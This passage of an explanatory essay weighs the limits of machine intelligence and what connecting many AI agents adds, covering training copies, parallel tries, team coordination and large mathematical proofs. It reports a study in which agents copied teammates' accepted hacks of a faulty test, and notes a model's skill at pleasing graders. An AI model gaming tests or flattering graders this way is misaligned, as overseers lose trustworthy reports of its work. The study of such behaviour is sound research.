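Experiments also take time, which was Kelly's argument against "thinkism". If a research project takes ten years and eight of them are spent on experiments, instant thinking would shorten it to eight years, a speedup of only 1.25 times. If a better mind also chose its experiments well enough to need only a quarter of them, the project would take two years. The value of a superhuman scientist therefore depends heavily on research judgement, where current models are weakest.

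Lastly, some calculations need too many steps. In November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a conjecture from 1979 about one of them, the permanent of a square table of numbers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* compares it with the determinant. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find large determinants quickly by a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size. With the best standard method, a table of 100 rows takes about 10³² steps, or four million years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second.

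AI has also found the exact limit of some improvements. Multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices) is the main calculation inside an AI model. With the school method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight. With the best method known before this autumn, the factor was about 5.2. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI found a method that lowers it to 2^2.25, or about 4.8, and proved that no method in the same model of computation can do better for very large tables. Even a far more intelligent machine could not find a method of that kind with a lower exponent.

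But people have often assumed limits that nobody had proved. HAWK's security rested on such an assumption. A large part of computer science rested on another, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI's models disproved it in October, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Even a proven limit usually applies to perfect answers in the worst case. A delivery company needs only a shorter route than its competitors use, even if it isn't the shortest possible.

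These limits are all above the human level. They allow a machine that is far better than people at most mental work, though they rule out an all-knowing one and make it unlikely that any machine will be 10,000 times better than people at forecasting the weather.

### Whether skill in checkable fields carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so its proof is harder to dismiss than earlier results as a case of AI solving famous problems that happened to suit it. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

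Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to ordinary professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Claude Fable 5.2, and scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on long projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results. The legal test also checks only whether a document meets a list of requirements, which is the easiest part of a lawyer's job to grade, and doesn't measure judgments such as whether a client should sue.

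The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that the skill carries over even to the rest of mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that proving theorems is not the creative core of the subject. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory, rather than Abel's proof, transformed algebra. Klainerman sees no way to train a machine to invent such a theory, because companies train models to optimise a goal, and nobody could have written down the goal "discover calculus". He adds that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them.

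The argument about goals would also rule out human mathematicians, since evolution optimised only for survival and reproduction and still produced Galois. Training towards one goal can create abilities that are not part of that goal. Klainerman has a stronger point that AI has not yet shown it can invent theories as important as Galois's, though this is already less clear-cut than it was. Root.cz notes that many of November's results come from a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers in several dimensions), which looks more like a new tool than a series of separate tricks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

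The evidence so far suggests that skill at one kind of task carries over only partly to others. Between August and November, AI went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to proving it, while scores on TASTE stayed flat or fell. If getting better at proofs automatically improved judgement, those scores should have risen too. Companies could try to train judgement directly by having one AI grade another's work, but Astra's skill at pleasing graders suggests that an AI trained this way could learn to please its grader instead.

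Judgement can still be checked, but only slowly. It usually becomes clear within a few years whether a research direction was good, and *IdeaTaste* will get a new set of papers each year to compare proposals with. Companies also have records of thousands of past experiments, including unpublished failures, and could train models to predict which ones worked. Slow feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines will have superhuman judgement by 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for 2046, because by then we will know which ideas from twenty years of research were good.

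## What connecting many machines adds

Connected copies of one model can pool what they learn, and agents can divide up a task and check one another's work. How much this adds depends more on the task than on the number of machines.

### Copies that learn for one another

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds have a large advantage over biological ones. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. A company can run many copies of a network with the same weights and give each copy different data. Copy *i* works out the change *g*ᵢ that would reduce its own errors, and every copy then makes the average change:

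new weights = old weights + (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_N) / N.

Each copy now benefits from all the data, although it has seen only a small part of it. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. We have to use language, and a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. Copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange information about all of them at once.

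Companies already train their largest models this way, which is how a model can get through more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. But each extra copy adds less than the one before, because averaging mainly removes noise. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that reaching a given standard takes roughly

S × (1 + B*/B)

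training steps. B is the amount of data the copies handle between them at each step, B* depends on the task, and S is the smallest possible number of steps. With enough copies to make B equal to B*, training takes 2S steps. Ten times as many copies would cut that to 1.1S, and no number of copies could cut it below S.

A larger limitation, and the one Sutton objected to, is that current models don't learn on the job. If an agent discovers a useful trick, its weights don't change, so the other copies don't learn it. If someone solves this problem, a million copies could pool more than 2,700 years of working experience every day. They would also come closer than any team of separate agents to the single mind that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

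### Many tries and many opinions

Agents can also work on the same problem separately. Suppose that each try has a chance *p* of success, and that a reliable checker recognises any correct answer. The chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

If *p* is only 0.001, the probability that at least one of 10,000 tries will succeed is 99.995%. The agents don't need to communicate, and one agent making 10,000 tries in a row would do just as well, so having many agents only saves time. It doesn't help at all if every copy lacks the same essential idea, because *p* is then zero.

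The checker has to be very accurate. About 10 of those 10,000 tries would be right, but a checker that wrongly passed 1% of the rest would also accept about 100 wrong answers, so only about one in eleven accepted answers would be right.

Many questions have no checker, and the agents can only average their opinions. If the errors of N copies correlate at *r*, the copies are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)*r*)

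independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, 10,000 copies are worth two, and their average has a typical error only about 29% smaller than one copy's. Ten agents whose errors correlated at 0.1 would be worth about five, so a small group of agents that think differently can easily beat a huge group of near-identical ones.

Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

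### Dividing a task

If a share *s* of a job has to be done in sequence and N agents split the rest evenly, the job goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/N)

times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 100 agents finish about 17 times as fast as one. Another 9,900 agents raise that only to about 20, and no number of agents can exceed 20.

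Even this assumes that coordination takes no extra work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks pointed out that N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than dividing the work saved. But token use is a measure of cost, and a company in a hurry might pay for a larger team.

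### Three large projects in mathematics

The largest team of agents so far to solve a famous problem worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's staff steered the search, though they did not write the proof. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other famous problems to this one and gave them that solution to work from. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found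 the proof.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while producing about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they evidently did most of their thinking alone. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, or about a hundred years for one agent. Nobody knows how many of them were necessary. OpenAI also switched to a better version of the model partway through, which may have mattered as much as the number of agents.

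The agents had a good starting point too. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already combined infinitely many well-behaved layers into flows that reach infinite speed, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining task was to make that force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with models from several companies, solved closely related problems at almost the same time. Progress therefore didn't require a large swarm, although OpenAI's, which cost several million dollars to run, got further.

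Coordination mattered more in the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and the agents had to rewrite a simplified version of the proof in Lean. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

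They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and others at Columbia University built. Peng's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's main feature as a shared tree of mathematical statements. An agent can prove one statement by assuming the statements below it are true, while other agents prove those. In 11 days, dozens of agents used this system to prove the 29,500 intermediate theorems they needed.

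People directed this project very little. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the agents what to do first. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but it doesn't detect that a statement is false before someone spends days trying to prove it.

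The agents had a plan to follow, because mathematicians had already worked out the whole argument. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job by hand, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But the result does show that a team of agents can keep a project coherent when it is far too long for one agent to remember.

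Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in November, about 1,000 agents running a newer model did the job again in 30 hours. That is about nine times as fast. If "dozens" means about 50, the speedup took 20 times as many agents, and some of it presumably came from the better model.

Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, had its agents translate the whole Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into computer-checked Lean code. The original has about 7,654 pages and the Lean version has about 16 million lines, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The company was unsure at first whether the translation would work, because the theorems and definitions build on one another and all had to stay consistent.

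A member of Axiom's staff told Mehta that the company imposed a hierarchy on the agents but did not dictate what every agent did, and that the agents found tasks for themselves.

### Teams compared with single agents

None of these projects included a comparison with a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions and about the same total computing. The teams had at most four agents, which worked separately and pooled their results, discussed the task as equals, reported to a coordinator, or both reported to a coordinator and discussed the task with each other.

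| Task | One agent | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Over all tasks and arrangements, the average success rate was 0.3% lower for teams than for single agents. In financial research, one agent could read a company's filings while another read the news. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on one another. A team would have one agent look up the recipe, another check the supplies and a third make the object, although the third could easily have done everything.

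Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table only partly supports this, since the best team still did slightly better at office work, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The AI models they tested are also more than a year old, and results from four agents are weak evidence about how 10,000 would perform.

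Giving a team and a single agent equal computing is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but it removes one of the main reasons to use a team. A team is a convenient way to use more computing on a question than one agent can in the time available. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question among several others, which search in parallel. In the company's own tests, this system did over 90% better than a single agent, according to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the gain to this extra computing.

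Teams can also save money by mixing strong and weak models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that a team with Claude Fable 5 as the planner and the cheaper Sonnet 5 doing the work did slightly worse on a web-search test than Fable 5 alone, reaching 96% of its score at 46% of the cost.

Projects whose parts all depend on one another remain the hardest to divide among agents. Anthropic tested this by having swarms of agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, and reports that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another. Newer models may cope better. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by November, Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, storage and windows.

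### Agents that check and copy one another

Agents without a program like Lean can check one another's answers, but the checker has to be good enough. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with older models on IQ questions. One model answered, another criticised the answer, a third suggested a revision, and the first tried again. Small models improved when a large model criticised them. Large models got worse when a small model criticised them, because they gave up correct answers. The largest models gained almost nothing from criticising themselves, as one would expect if a model tends to miss the same mistakes when checking as when answering.

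Agents that read one another's work can also learn to cheat from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions were to report such a problem and not to write code just to get past the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

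An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw the cheat in the team's records still used it. A teammate's warning that the test was faulty worked better if it came before the records marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been marked as accepted.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

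These experiments covered only one kind of cheating, and about four fifths of the agents ran on the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In the large networks, the cheating also did not spread to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But the results show a general problem with connecting agents, which is that reading one another's work makes them less independent. This raises the correlation *r* between their errors, so a large group is equivalent to fewer separate opinions.

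### Groups of people

Psychologists have asked whether human groups have a general ability, much like *g* in individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation. That factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the cleverest member's (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak.

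Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017, from three studies with 312 people, that members' own IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking made no difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data, also in 2017, and found little support for a single factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and found that how a group worked together predicted its results better than its members' skill did. Their analysis is much larger, but Woolley's team had collected much of the data, so it is not a fully independent test.

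Collective intelligence in this sense compares groups with other groups, so a group could score high and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested that in 2006 with a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9. Groups of three, four or five solved it in fewer steps than the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs did only as well as the better of two individuals. The puzzle suits groups unusually well, because a member who spots the right answer can easily prove it to the others.

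### When a network outdoes its best member

Machines seem to follow the same pattern. A network is most likely to beat its best member if the work splits into nearly independent parts and a reliable checker tests each one. In the Fermat project, Lean checked the proofs, so no agent had to rely on another's unchecked work. A network is likely to do worse than its best member if each step depends on the one before, if weak members can persuade strong ones to abandon correct answers, or if mistakes spread faster than warnings.

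The answer also depends on how much time the network's best member has. OpenAI's 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours, which one of them almost certainly couldn't have done in that time. One agent might have found the same proof in a hundred years, in which case the network only added speed, not the ability to solve new problems. But a single agent would probably lose track of such a long project, as Anthropic's did at first, so a well-organised network may also finish work that its best member never could.

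The 100 trillion agents that Son expects by 2040 would help far more with some problems than with others. If each made one independent try and a checker could recognise a right answer, they would almost certainly solve a problem that a single try had a one in 10 trillion chance of solving. If they could only average their opinions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 100 trillion would be about as accurate as the average of two independent agents, and so would the average of 10,000.
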